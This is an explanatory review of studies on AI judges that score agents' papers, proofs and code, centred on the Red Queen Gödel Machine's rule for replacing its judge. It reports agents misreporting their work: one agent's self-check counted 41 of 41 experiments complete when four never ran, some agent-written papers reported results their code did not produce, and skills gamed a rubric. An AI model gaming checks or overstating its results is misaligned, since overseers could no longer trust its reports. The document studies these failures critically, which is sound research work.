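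The opposite rule, which rejects a decision if either judge objects, does a little better. The published counts imply that it would catch 144 of the 159 mistakes and reach a balanced accuracy of 78.6%. It would also reject 360 sound decisions, a third of all the sound ones. Which rule is better depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict. The stricter rule may suit a search that can easily produce another version, but a search that evaluates few versions would lose too much good work.

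The spreadsheet study includes a similar but larger comparison, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger and more expensive model, regraded 303 workbooks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already judged. Their scores had a correlation of 0.90, and both judges ranked the three tested agents in the same order. When they disagreed on a criterion, Fable reported a violation 60% of the time. Sol is known to miss violations, so some of Fable's extra reports may be correct, but the correlation doesn't measure how many. The comparison showed no sign of self-preference. An agent running on Fable trailed one running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 11.3 points under the Sol judge and by 11.6 under the Fable judge.

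### Proofs: agreement on averages and on single proofs

Grading a competition proof resembles the spreadsheet task, since the grader can have a correct solution and a marking scheme. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, a single-call judge that uses both. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem, a candidate proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines specific to that problem, and the model returns a grade out of 7.

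To test ProofAutoGrader, researchers had human experts grade proofs by 14 publicly available models on 60 problems. The researchers then compared each model's average grade from the experts with its average from ProofAutoGrader. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

These figures measure how well the grader ranks models, which it can do despite making many mistakes on individual proofs. If it is too generous as often as it is too harsh, the mistakes largely cancel in the average. IMO-GradingBench, which the same team built from 1,000 human-graded proofs, tests grades on individual proofs. In the team's test, the models received only the problem and the proof, without a reference or guidelines, and the best of them put little more than half of the proofs in the correct one of four grade bands. The two results therefore differ both in the information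 the grader had and in whether its errors could cancel.

A search also compares averages (the share of each prover's proofs that the grader passes), so some noise in single verdicts does no harm. But the 14 models ranged from weak to very strong, so they are easier to rank than successive versions of one prover. Averaging would also not remove a grader's bias toward a particular style of proof if one version used that style more than the others.

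### Papers: what a reviewer can tell from the text

AI judges of papers are usually tested on whether they can reproduce a conference's decisions. The AI Scientist, a system that takes a project from an idea to a finished manuscript, includes an automated reviewer. Lu and colleagues tested an early version of this reviewer in a 2024 preprint, then published the system in *Nature* in 2026 as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The early version used GPT-4o to write several reviews of a paper's text and then combined them. Its balanced accuracy was 65% on 500 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022.

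The human benchmark of 66% came from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. The AI reviewer and the humans had similar totals but made different mistakes. The AI reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the corresponding human rate was 17%. It rejected 39% of the accepted papers, compared with 52% for the humans. The AI reviewer would therefore be riskier to use in a search, because false acceptances let a writer improve its score without improving its papers. The ICLR decisions had also been public for some time, so GPT-4o's training data may have included some of them.

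*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which also judges from the manuscript alone, on 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. The tool gave the accepted papers an average of 5.59 out of 10 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The gap between the human referees' scores was 1.52, but those scores helped determine the decisions, so the comparison favors the referees. The tool gives no explicit verdict, so the researchers read each review and decided whether it amounted to acceptance. By this reading, the tool accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones, for a balanced accuracy of 62%.

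The researchers then used the tool to score 117 papers that three agents had written on 13 computer science topics. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 that the researchers calculated for a typical ICLR submission. But by the same reading of the reviews, the tool accepted only 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 52% of rejected human papers, so its average score and its verdicts led to different conclusions about Claude Code.

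These numbers also show how badly a calibration can transfer from human papers to AI ones. With the rates of 76% and 52% from the human papers, the usual correction for a judge's errors puts Claude Code's share of good papers at

(0.41 − 0.52) / (0.76 − 0.52) = −0.46

A share can't be negative, so the reviewer's error rates on papers by Claude Code must differ from those the researchers measured on human papers, which makes the correction invalid.

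### What changes when reviewers open the files

In a second review of the same 117 papers, each of the three writing agents reviewed every paper, including its own, with read-only access to the code and logs. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for those of Kimi Code, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Access to the files may not explain the whole change, because the second review also used different reviewers and instructions.

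Two of the researchers checked each paper against its files and found errors that a reader could not have detected from the manuscript alone. Reported results did not match the experiment's output in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 77% of Kimi Code's and 5% of Codex's. The researchers had the AI reviews while checking, so their findings were not independent. Still, comparing a number in a paper with a number in a file takes less judgment than assessing originality. A search that used the manuscript-only scores would have ranked Claude Code above Codex, even though Claude Code's papers had mismatched results about six times as often.

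In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave their judge both the files and a detailed list of conditions. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and said what each would have to show to succeed. For a method that chooses where to take measurements, for example, the strongest result required matching the accuracy of two older methods with at most half the measurements, on at least four of five test problems. An AI agent turned the scientists' answers into draft task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The judge, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, then checked each condition against the submitted paper, code and logs.

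The researchers compared this judge with human experts. Each expert read three follow-ups to their own paper, without knowing which agents had written them, and answered three questions. The researchers then split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the judge's verdicts included each one.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, of those covered | Judge agreed, of all |
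|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What would a referee object to? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it close to the original in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The judge did best on the question whose conditions the scientists had written. On quality and impact, it shared fewer than half of their criticisms. One scientist objected that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had found the discussion of earlier work substantial because the paper compared its method with the main alternatives. A judge using a rubric can more easily check whether such comparisons are present than whether they support an argument.

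The perfect score in the first row calls for some caution because this test starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it mainly measures how many of their objections the judge shares. It is a poor measure of false alarms, since a judge that objected to everything would do very well. None of the 135 papers in the full benchmark met all the conditions, so there is no clear success to test whether the judge would recognize one.

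Lee and colleagues also ran two judges four times each on the same 52 submitted papers. A judge running on Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer all four times on 93% to 95% of individual conditions, and the GPT-6 Astra judge did so on 88% to 90%. On overall grades, however, the Astra judge was consistent for 86.5% of papers and the Opus judge for only 57.7%. A paper passes a stage only if it meets every condition in that stage, so one changed answer can alter its grade. High agreement on individual criteria, as in the spreadsheet study, therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdict on the whole work, which a search would normally use, will be stable.

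Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (July 2026) made the comparison on a much smaller scale in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who had written those papers to review the results. These reviewers scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6 and would have rejected both. AI review tools were milder, and the agents relied on the most lenient of them. Two papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but unlike in a test on a fixed set of papers, the agents could use reviewers' verdicts as they wrote and give more weight to the favorable ones.

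### Agreement before and after selection

Most of the studies above measure judges on work that was not selected to satisfy them. A search does select for work that satisfies the judge. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 drafts, half of them good, and accepts all the good ones. Of the 100 bad drafts, it rejects 90 because they lack an obvious comparison with earlier methods, which it always notices. The other 10 report numbers that their code did not produce, which the reviewer never notices because it reads only the text. It therefore accepts 110 drafts (55%) and agrees with the ground truth on 190 (95%).

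A search now edits the writer to raise its score from this reviewer. Telling the writer always to include the comparison raises the score, even if the writer sometimes invents the results. If every draft eventually contains the comparison but half still rest on invented numbers, the reviewer accepts them all. Its acceptance rate rises from 55% to 100% while the share of good papers stays at 50%, so its agreement with the ground truth falls from 95% to 50%. Retesting it on the original 200 drafts would still give 95% agreement.

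Real searches may not go this badly, since some edits that please a reviewer also make papers better. We can't predict which will happen from the agreement rate on the original drafts, however many are sampled. The outcome depends on which mistakes the reviewer misses and how easily a writer can make more of them. The 11% of violations that the spreadsheet judge missed would matter little if they were scattered at random, but a great deal if they were all of one kind that an agent could learn to produce.

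*Into the Unknown* gives a small example of a check that stops measuring what it should. Its agents could restart up to five times to review and improve their own submissions. The researchers audited 64 runs and found that the agent checked its work too leniently in 58. One agent left some planned experiments out of its launch script, then based its completion check on the script instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned ones had never run, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

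To learn how a judge performs under selection, researchers would have to sample drafts from the end of a search, including those the judge accepted, and have experts grade them with access to the code.

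## The Red Queen experiment: how an evolving judge selects agents

A fixed judge can become less reliable as a search optimizes for its scores. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore replaces its judge several times during a search, each time with one that scores better on a fixed test. The name comes from biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because the species around them do too.

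The search still needs ground truth, but to test the judges rather than every new paper or proof. Conference decisions on a few hundred existing papers can be enough for a whole search.

### A workspace that contains its own judge

Each entry in the RQGM's archive is a workspace, a body of code that contains several agents, whereas each entry in the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines is a single agent. When the task is writing papers, the agents are a writer, a reviewer and a meta-agent that edits the workspace. The writer and the reviewer can share code, so a fix to the routine that parses the model's answers may help both. As in *Hyperagents*, the meta-agent can also rewrite its own instructions, but it can't change the program that runs the search and records the scores.

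The first workspace is very simple. In the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the first reviewer has to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and make a decision. The only standard for acceptance in its instructions is "a top ML venue".

Since every workspace has its own reviewer, a search that creates 280 workspaces also creates up to 280 reviewers. A frozen copy of only one reviewer judges all the writers' drafts. The search tests the others on papers whose real conference decisions are known, and these challengers may later replace the judge.

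A workspace's score is the average of its agents' scores. If the judge accepts 40% of the writer's drafts and the workspace's own reviewer judges 80% of real papers correctly, the workspace scores 60%. A mediocre writer can therefore survive because it shares a workspace with a good reviewer. For this reason, Iacob and colleagues select two kinds of winner: a specialist, with the best record in one role, and a generalist, with the best average across roles.

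### The search, step by step

1. The search freezes the first reviewer as the judge and sets a checkpoint.
2. Until the checkpoint, it either creates a new workspace or tests an existing one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule decides which, so the archive grows more slowly than the number of tests.
3. To create a workspace, the search picks a parent with a promising clade (the parent and all its descendants). If the parent has no results on training examples yet, it first tries a few. The meta-agent reads these results, together with the ancestors' results and code changes, and writes an edited copy.
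4. To test a workspace, the search picks the agent in it that has had the fewest tests and gives it one task. A writer drafts a paper from a title and abstract, and the frozen judge accepts or rejects the draft. A reviewer assesses a real paper, and the search compares its verdict with the conference's decision. Either way, the search records one success or one failure.
5. At the checkpoint, the search compares the judge with its challengers on the anchor, the fixed set of examples with known answers. The highest score wins, and the current judge stays in a tie.
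6. If a challenger wins, the search freezes it as the new judge, erases every score that depended on the old one, and recalculates the clade scores. It then continues to the next checkpoint.

The meta-agent never receives the results from step 4, so it has more difficulty tailoring its edits to the examples that determine which workspaces do well.

Erasing old scores matters because two judges may have different standards. Suppose the first judge accepts 30 of writer A's 40 drafts, and its stricter successor accepts 4 of A's next 20. Writer B, created after the change, gets 8 of 20 accepted. If the search kept the old scores, A's acceptance rate would be 34 out of 60, or 57%, and A would rank above B, whose rate is 40%, even though the current judge accepts B's drafts twice as often.

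The search keeps any result that did not depend on the old judge, such as a reviewer's verdicts on real papers or a coder's test results. It can also keep old drafts and show them to the new judge instead of writing new ones. It does this only when it returns to a workspace, because many old workspaces will never be worth revisiting.

Frequent replacements would waste a lot of work, so the gaps between checkpoints double. They fall after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, up to 8,192 in a search with a budget of 12,288. A change of judge after c evaluations can erase at most c scores. The doubling schedule could therefore erase at most

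1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383 scores

over the whole search. A checkpoint after every evaluation would raise this maximum to about 75.5 million. Doubling also gives the later judges more influence, since the last two epochs each cover a third of the budget.

Changing judges also means that writers' acceptance rates can't be compared directly across the whole search. A writer with a 60% acceptance rate from a strict judge may be better than one with 80% from a lenient judge. Iacob and colleagues therefore pick the best writer under each judge, then compare these finalists using the fixed panel of four reviewers. Scores for judges and coders are comparable because the search tests them on the same ground truth throughout.

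### How the search compares judges

A judge that was right 8 times out of 10 and one that was right 80 times out of 100 have the same measured accuracy, but there is more evidence for the second. The RQGM allows for this with the same cautious estimate that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses for its final choice, which Iacob and colleagues call best-belief:

best-belief = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

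The Beta distribution describes how likely each possible value of the true success rate is, given the results so far and no prior preference among the values. Eight successes and two failures give Beta(9, 3), for which the probability that the true rate is below x is

55x⁹(1 − x)² + 11x¹⁰(1 − x) + x¹¹

This equals 5% when x is about 0.53. For 80 successes and 20 failures, the distribution is Beta(81, 21), which is much narrower, and its 5th percentile is about 0.73.

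| Correct verdicts | Measured accuracy | Best-belief |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.53 |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 0.67 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.73 |

The search considers only candidates with at least five results, and even a perfect score on five examples isn't enough to replace a judge that scored 80 out of 100.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write in *who evaluates the evaluator*, a post about the system, that a challenger takes over only when they are "fairly sure" that it is better. The rule is less strict. It compares the two cautious estimates without testing whether the difference could be due to chance, so a challenger with 81 correct verdicts out of 100 replaces a judge with 80. It can also replace a better judge with a worse one that has more evidence behind it. In the table, a judge with 9 out of 10 would lose to a challenger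 with 75 out of 100.

### What the guarantee covers

Q is a judge's true accuracy on the anchor. If the search measured Q exactly for every candidate, each replacement would raise Q. With 100 equally weighted examples, there could be at most 100 replacements, since each new judge would have to get at least one more example right than the judge it replaced.

In practice the search only has estimates. If every estimate is within η of the true value, then

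Q(new judge) ≥ Q(old judge) − 2η

The error counts twice because the measured accuracy can be too low for the old judge and too high for the new one. With η = 3 points, a judge with a true accuracy of 82% might measure 79%, and a challenger with a true accuracy of 77% might measure 80%. The challenger would then replace the old judge despite being 5 points worse, which is within the permitted 6 points.

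More tests make η smaller, but best-belief is deliberately low, and this gap counts as part of the error. Iacob and colleagues' general bound allows a gap of up to 22 points between best-belief and the mean of the Beta distribution after 100 tests. Doubling that gap would permit a drop of 44 points, so the formal guarantee is too loose to be of much use for searches of this size. The rule should still do much better than its bound, because best-belief underestimates two judges with similar records by similar amounts. If both have given one verdict on each of the 100 examples, it ranks them in the same order as their measured accuracy.

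Even a perfect comparison would show only that the new judge is more accurate on the anchor, not that it is more accurate on the drafts it will assess next. The guarantee would still hold if a reviewer became better at predicting conference decisions by recognizing weak experiments but remained just as likely to accept a draft with invented results.

It also does not show that the writers improve from one judge to the next. Iacob and colleagues prove that the theory of the Huxley-Gödel Machine applies within each epoch, while the judge stays fixed. A new judge changes the goal, so a writer that does better under the new judge may do worse under the old one. The single-epoch result also assumes that the judge stays the same throughout the epoch. If the company that runs the underlying model updates that model without notice, the judge can change even though its code has not.

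### A penalty for accepting the old judge's favorites

AI reviewers tend to accept AI-written papers more readily than human ones, and an anchor that contains only human papers can't reveal this. Iacob and colleagues add a second test for the paper reviewers. When a new judge takes over, the search collects the AI-written papers that the old judge had accepted. In the next epoch, reviewers earn credit for rejecting papers from this adversarial pool. At the next checkpoint, the candidates compete on a combined score:

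score = ½ × accuracy on accepted papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected

The first two terms use the human papers in the anchor. The search uses the cautious best-belief estimate for each of the three terms. If the rates were known exactly, four made-up reviewers would score as follows.

| Reviewer | Accepted papers right | Rejected papers right | Pool rejected | Score |
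|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 90% | 80% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Strict | 80% | 80% | 70% | 0.78 |

The weights ensure that a reviewer gains nothing by accepting everything or rejecting everything. But they also let the strict reviewer win even though it judges 80% of the human papers correctly and the lenient one 85%. With a pool in use, a new judge can be less accurate on the anchor than the old one. The guarantee then applies to the combined score, and it needs a further allowance because the pool changes with each replacement. The pool has a weight of one quarter, so changing it can move a judge's score by up to 25 points.

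A more basic problem is that nobody has checked whether the papers in the pool deserve rejection. If 40% of them were good, a reviewer that judged every paper correctly would reject only 60% of the pool and score 0.90. A reviewer that was equally good on human papers but rejected anything that looked machine-written would score 1.00. The search can therefore use the pool to make judges stricter, but this can also reward them for detecting AI text instead of assessing the research.

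### The anchors and how the data are divided

Each type of judge has its own anchor, which Iacob and colleagues divide into training, validation and test examples. The meta-agent can learn from results on the training examples. Scores on the validation examples guide the search and decide which judge takes over. The search does not use the test examples, which are for the final measurement.

| Judge | Anchor | Judge's examples (training / validation / test) | What the judged agent works on |
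|---|---|---|---|
| Paper reviewer | Conference decisions from APReS | 100 / 100 / 100 papers | Titles and abstracts of the same papers |
| Proof grader | Human grades from IMO-GradingBench | 100 / 100 / 100 proofs | Olympiad problems, 20 of them in the final measurement |
| Code reviewer for Polyglot | Accepted and rejected code changes from CRAVE | 100 / 100 / 100 changes | 10 / 49 / 166 programming exercises |
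| Code reviewer for DeepSWE | Passing and failing patches from DeepSWE | 56 / 114 / 56 patches | 28 / 57 / 28 programming tasks |

The paper anchor comes from *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system originally built to predict how often other researchers will cite a paper and then revise its text to raise the prediction. For this, the team collected 26,707 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR (2024 and 2025) and NeurIPS (2023 and 2024). Of these, 13,222 were accepted, 8,916 were rejected and 4,569 were withdrawn. Accepted papers make up almost half of the collection, a much higher share than at the conferences themselves, because NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

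The RQGM's samples are slightly more balanced, with exactly 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers in each part. A reviewer that learns from this balance to accept about half of what it reads would be too lenient at a real conference. It could be far too lenient with an AI writer if most of the writer's drafts are poor.

Zhao and colleagues also note that the two committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, as two committees had in 2014. In a balanced set like the RQGM's, a second committee would match only about 66% of the decisions. So a challenger that beats the current judge by a few papers out of 100 may have become better only at predicting particular committees' preferences, not at recognizing good research. The papers and decisions have also been public for a year or more, so GPT-5.5 may have seen some of them in training, even though the test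 papers were kept out of the search.

The proof anchor is a sample of 300 human-graded proofs from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, with similar proportions of high and low grades in each part. AI models wrote these proofs, so this anchor resembles the work being judged more closely than the paper anchor does.

For Polyglot, the coder's ground truth is a set of tests, and the code reviewer also judges the quality of each patch. The reviewer's anchor, CRAVE, consists of pull requests (proposed changes to real software projects) that maintainers accepted or rejected, whereas the Polyglot coder solves short, self-contained exercises. A maintainer may reject a correct change because it doesn't fit the project's plans, a reason that doesn't apply to exercises. Success on CRAVE is therefore only indirect evidence that a reviewer can judge the coder's patches.

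The DeepSWE anchor avoids much of this mismatch. DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks from 91 software repositories, and its official records contain thousands of attempts by AI models. For each task, Iacob and colleagues took one patch that had passed the tests and one that had failed, both by Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The patches therefore all come from AI models working on tasks like the coder's own, and the two patches for each task differ mainly in correctness.

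DeepSWE has no official split between training and test tasks, so the researchers made one. They ranked the tasks by how often the three models had failed, then assigned whole repositories to each part so that the parts had similar difficulty and a similar mix of programming languages. A coder therefore can't learn about a test repository from the training tasks. Neither the coder nor the reviewer sees the tests or the reference solution during a task. The search does have the test results for the coder's patches, which makes it possible to check whether a judge that does better on the anchor also does better on the new work.

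### Models and the comparison system

The main paper, proof and Polyglot searches use GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting for every agent, including the meta-agent. The DeepSWE searches use GPT-6 Astra, at the low setting for the coder and reviewer and the high setting for the meta-agent.

GPT-5.5 also runs the panels that evaluate the finished writers and provers. The four paper reviewers have different instructions and origins, but all of them use GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers. Iacob and colleagues call the panel diverse, but it is less diverse than one with models from several companies, so agreement among the four reviewers is weak evidence that a paper is good.

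The comparison system, HGM-H, combines the workspace design of *Hyperagents* with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and its judge never changes. For papers, the judge is the reviewer prompt from Sakana AI's AI Scientist, and for proofs it is Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader. For coding, HGM-H uses only the tests. An HGM-H search can also produce improved reviewers and graders, and one of each later joined the panels, but they never replace the judge that scores the writers or provers.

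HGM-H and the RQGM therefore differ in more than one way. HGM-H's paper writers are always judged with a prompt that people designed, while the RQGM starts with a bare instruction and lets the search develop it. If the designed prompt is too harsh to distinguish weak drafts from slightly better ones, the RQGM could win because it has a more useful judge, even if replacing judges had no further benefit. Iacob and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that turn off one part of the method at a time, and these are better suited to showing what replacement itself contributes.

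### Where the cost goes

The anchor needs few human labels because the search can reuse them. A conference decision on an existing paper can be used to test every reviewer that the search creates. In a search with 12,288 evaluations, 100 validation papers are enough to check thousands of reviewers' verdicts, so the search uses each label dozens of times. Humans judge none of the thousands of new drafts. A human verdict on a new draft would apply only to that draft, and the next version of the writer will produce different ones.

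Reusing the same 100 papers to compare many challengers makes the best one's measured accuracy too high, an effect called the winner's curse. The 100 separate test papers can show how much of the improvement is real, but only for human-written papers.

Because the human labels are already available, almost all of the remaining resources go to computation. Iacob and colleagues measure it in blended tokens, which count each token a model writes as five tokens that it reads, because output is more expensive. In the three searches with GPT-5.5, validation took 65% to 69% of the tokens. This covers writing the drafts, proofs or patches, judging them, and testing the judges on the anchor. Editing the workspaces took 18% to 23%, and trying them on training examples took 12% to 14%.

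The DeepSWE searches used an even smaller share of their tokens on editing, because each attempt at a task can run to 250 steps. Validation took about 68% of the tokens in the RQGM's search and 70% in HGM-H's, while editing took 4% and 3%. Over the full search, the RQGM used 2.88 billion blended tokens and HGM-H used 2.53 billion, so adding an evolving reviewer increased token use by about 14%.

Testing costs much more than editing, so Iacob and colleagues tried a cheaper model for the tests in a separate paper-reviewing experiment. GPT-5.5 still edited the workspaces, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model, did the writing and reviewing during the search. They report that this cut the search cost by a factor of about 13, and that the selected reviewer was almost as accurate as one from a search that used only GPT-5.5. Both reviewers ran on GPT-5.5 in the final test.

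The lower price accounts for only part of the saving. Editing makes up about 20% of the cost and stays at the GPT-5.5 price, while the other 80% falls to a tenth:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28

That makes the search about 3.6 times cheaper for the same number of tokens. The rest of the saving comes from the mixed search finding its selected reviewer sooner, after 6.68 million tokens. Those tokens cost as much as 1.87 million at the GPT-5.5 price, so a 13-fold saving implies that the search with GPT-5.5 alone needed about 24 million. The team ran only one search of each kind, so the earlier success may be partly luck. Nicholas Lane, one of the researchers, calls the saving "a narrow result" in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), and the team has yet to test whether it extends to proofs or code.

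## Other experiments that improve agents with learned judges

The RQGM needs about a hundred labelled examples to choose each of its judges. Other groups have tried using ten or none. Some also retrain the model on the judge's verdicts, which gives it many more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### A metric built from ten reference examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write, revise and retire their own skills. A skill is reusable know-how that the agent stores outside the language model, whose weights stay fixed. The agent needs a score to decide which skills to keep, because many of them may be worthless. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which agents given skills written by language models did no better than agents without skills.

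Many tasks have no reliable score, so a second loop builds one from small detectors, each of which looks for a single flaw. For a report, one detector might look for claims without a source and another for repeated paragraphs. The loop tries combinations of detectors and keeps the better ones. The result is a metric that people can read, unlike a language model's opinion.

The metric must agree with ten reference items, which anchor the search for it. A consensus term also guides the search, using many unlabelled outputs. The researchers then audit the metric on a second set of reference items that the loop never reads.

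The audit is an important guard against the winner's curse because there are only ten items. If each item had a yes-or-no label and 1,000 independent detectors guessed at random, there would be a 62% chance that at least one got all ten right.

Zhang and colleagues call the combination of the two loops Double Ratchet. They tested it on short programming problems, database queries and written reports, and compared it with the same skill loop guided by ground truth or, where there was none, by the best available rubric (a list of criteria for scoring a work). The measure was how much of the improvement survived the switch:

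retained share = gain with the evolved metric ÷ gain with the better standard

If using ground truth raised an agent's score on held-out tasks from 40% to 60%, and using the evolved metric raised it to 58%, the retained share would be 18 of the 20 points, or 90%. The reported values run from 88% to 110%. A value above 100% may only reflect noise, and the ratio doesn't show how large the gains were.

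For reports the comparison is weaker, because the better standard was itself a rubric, and the evolved skills gamed it. A separate judge, not the metric loop, exposed the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge, which took the task into account, then preferred the new reports to those from before the search in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

The most useful ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system, took away the safeguards that tie the metric to its anchor. The metric collapsed into a detector that distinguished nothing, probably because detectors can easily agree without labels if they never find a fault. Removing the rules for retiring old detectors did not cause this collapse.

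### Improvement without labels

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no anchor. Its system improves while it works on a single task, then resets before the next one. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator inspects the result with tools. In a budget workbook, for instance, the evaluator can read the cells and recompute the totals, while a simpler check would only confirm that the right headings exist. Both roles run on the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the system edits only their instructions, checklists and procedures.

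A proposed evaluator examines the same outputs as the current one. A fixed reviewer, which is another call to the same model, compares their reports twice, switching the order the second time. The proposed evaluator replaces the current one only if its report wins both times. A proposed actor must produce a new output that beats the best one so far, so it gets no credit when a better evaluator recognizes that an earlier output was good.

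The official checks score the final outputs and are not used for the improvement. The table gives the share of tasks passed, averaged over three runs, on AutomationBench (600 office workflows) and a banking benchmark (97 customer-service tasks).

| Method | AutomationBench | Banking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the first evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% |
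| RQGM, adapted to run without labels | 33.7% | 41.2% |
| Verify by Doing, without active inspection | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Verify by Doing, with a fixed evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Verify by Doing, complete | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Search guided by the real benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Letting the evaluator change adds 1.6 points on the first benchmark and 2.4 on the second. Results for the same method varied by about 2 points between runs, so both gains could be due to chance. Active inspection adds slightly more, 2.7 and 3.5 points. Using the real scores helps more than either, but the last row also uses a different search method, which accounts for some unknown part of its lead.

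Lin and colleagues tested a modified version of the RQGM, so its place in this table does not measure how well the original system works. They replaced its labelled anchor with whatever the agent could observe, and gave it six attempts per task instead of thousands of evaluations. Their result does suggest that the rule for replacing judges is much less useful when there are no labels to apply it to.

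Longer searches without labels can fail in a way that six attempts may not reveal. *DecoEvo* (2026) describes a search that edits two sets of written instructions, one for answering medical questions and one for writing the rubrics that score the answers. In one variant, a single score decided which edits to keep in both sets. At the last checkpoint its internal score was still high, at 89.1, but its score under the official, fixed rubric had peaked and then fallen. *DecoEvo* points out that when the same score selects everything, an edit that makes the rubric easier to satisfy looks like progress. A search with a fixed rubric writer levelled off instead. The best final result came from a version that edited both sets but decided separately which edits to keep in each.

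### A proof checker as the source of reward

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the judge's verdicts to update the model's weights. It trains a verifier to grade mathematical proofs, then trains a proof generator to earn high grades from that verifier. The verifier gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

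The first labels came from people. The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs for them, and asked mathematical experts to grade a random sample. If the expert's grade is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has a loophole, because when an expert has given a proof 0, the verifier gets full marks for also giving 0, even if the mistake it describes doesn't exist. A generator that tried to correct its proofs from such criticism would learn nothing useful. The experts therefore also graded a sample of the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier on those grades to judge whether the reported mistakes are real. The verifier's reward became its grading score multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so invented mistakes lower its reward.

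With this addition, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its grading accuracy stayed the same. But the meta-verifier assigned both quality scores, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them. Some of the increase may reflect a closer fit to the meta-verifier's scoring instead of better criticism.

The generator also has to assess its own work, because it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes in them. It writes a proof followed by a self-assessment and, provided the format is right, earns

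0.76 × (verifier's grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade) × (quality of its self-assessment)

A generator that claims full marks for a worthless proof gets 0, while one that correctly explains why the proof fails can get 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1, so the generator has some incentive to admit a failure but a much stronger one to write a good proof.

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find and expert grading takes longer. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling by running the verifier many times on each proof. When one of the resulting analyses reported a mistake, they ran several meta-verifications and took a vote on whether it was real. Each proof got the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses supported, or full marks if no analysis found a real mistake. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

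This process replaced human labels only in the last two training rounds. The team's quality checks found that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but the paper gives no agreement rate. Repeated readings help with flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. If each reading had an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, all eight readings would miss it only 5.8% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises a flaw, the flawed work would still earn full marks after any number of readings, and training on that label would reinforce the blind spot.

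The final tests on competition problems are more independent because mathematical experts graded them. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the top human score was 90. These results depended on a large search at test time, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems is less reliable because DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading.

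The contest results show that a learned judge can guide a model to proofs that experts accept. It is unclear how much the meta-verifier or the automatic labels contributed, because no reported experiment trains the same generator with a weaker or fixed verifier.

### One model as writer and judge

In earlier work, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues used a single model to write answers and judge them. They trained the model on its own preferences, and the updated model judged the next round of answers. Training could therefore improve the model's judging as well as its writing, but errors in its judgment could also carry over into its next set of training data.

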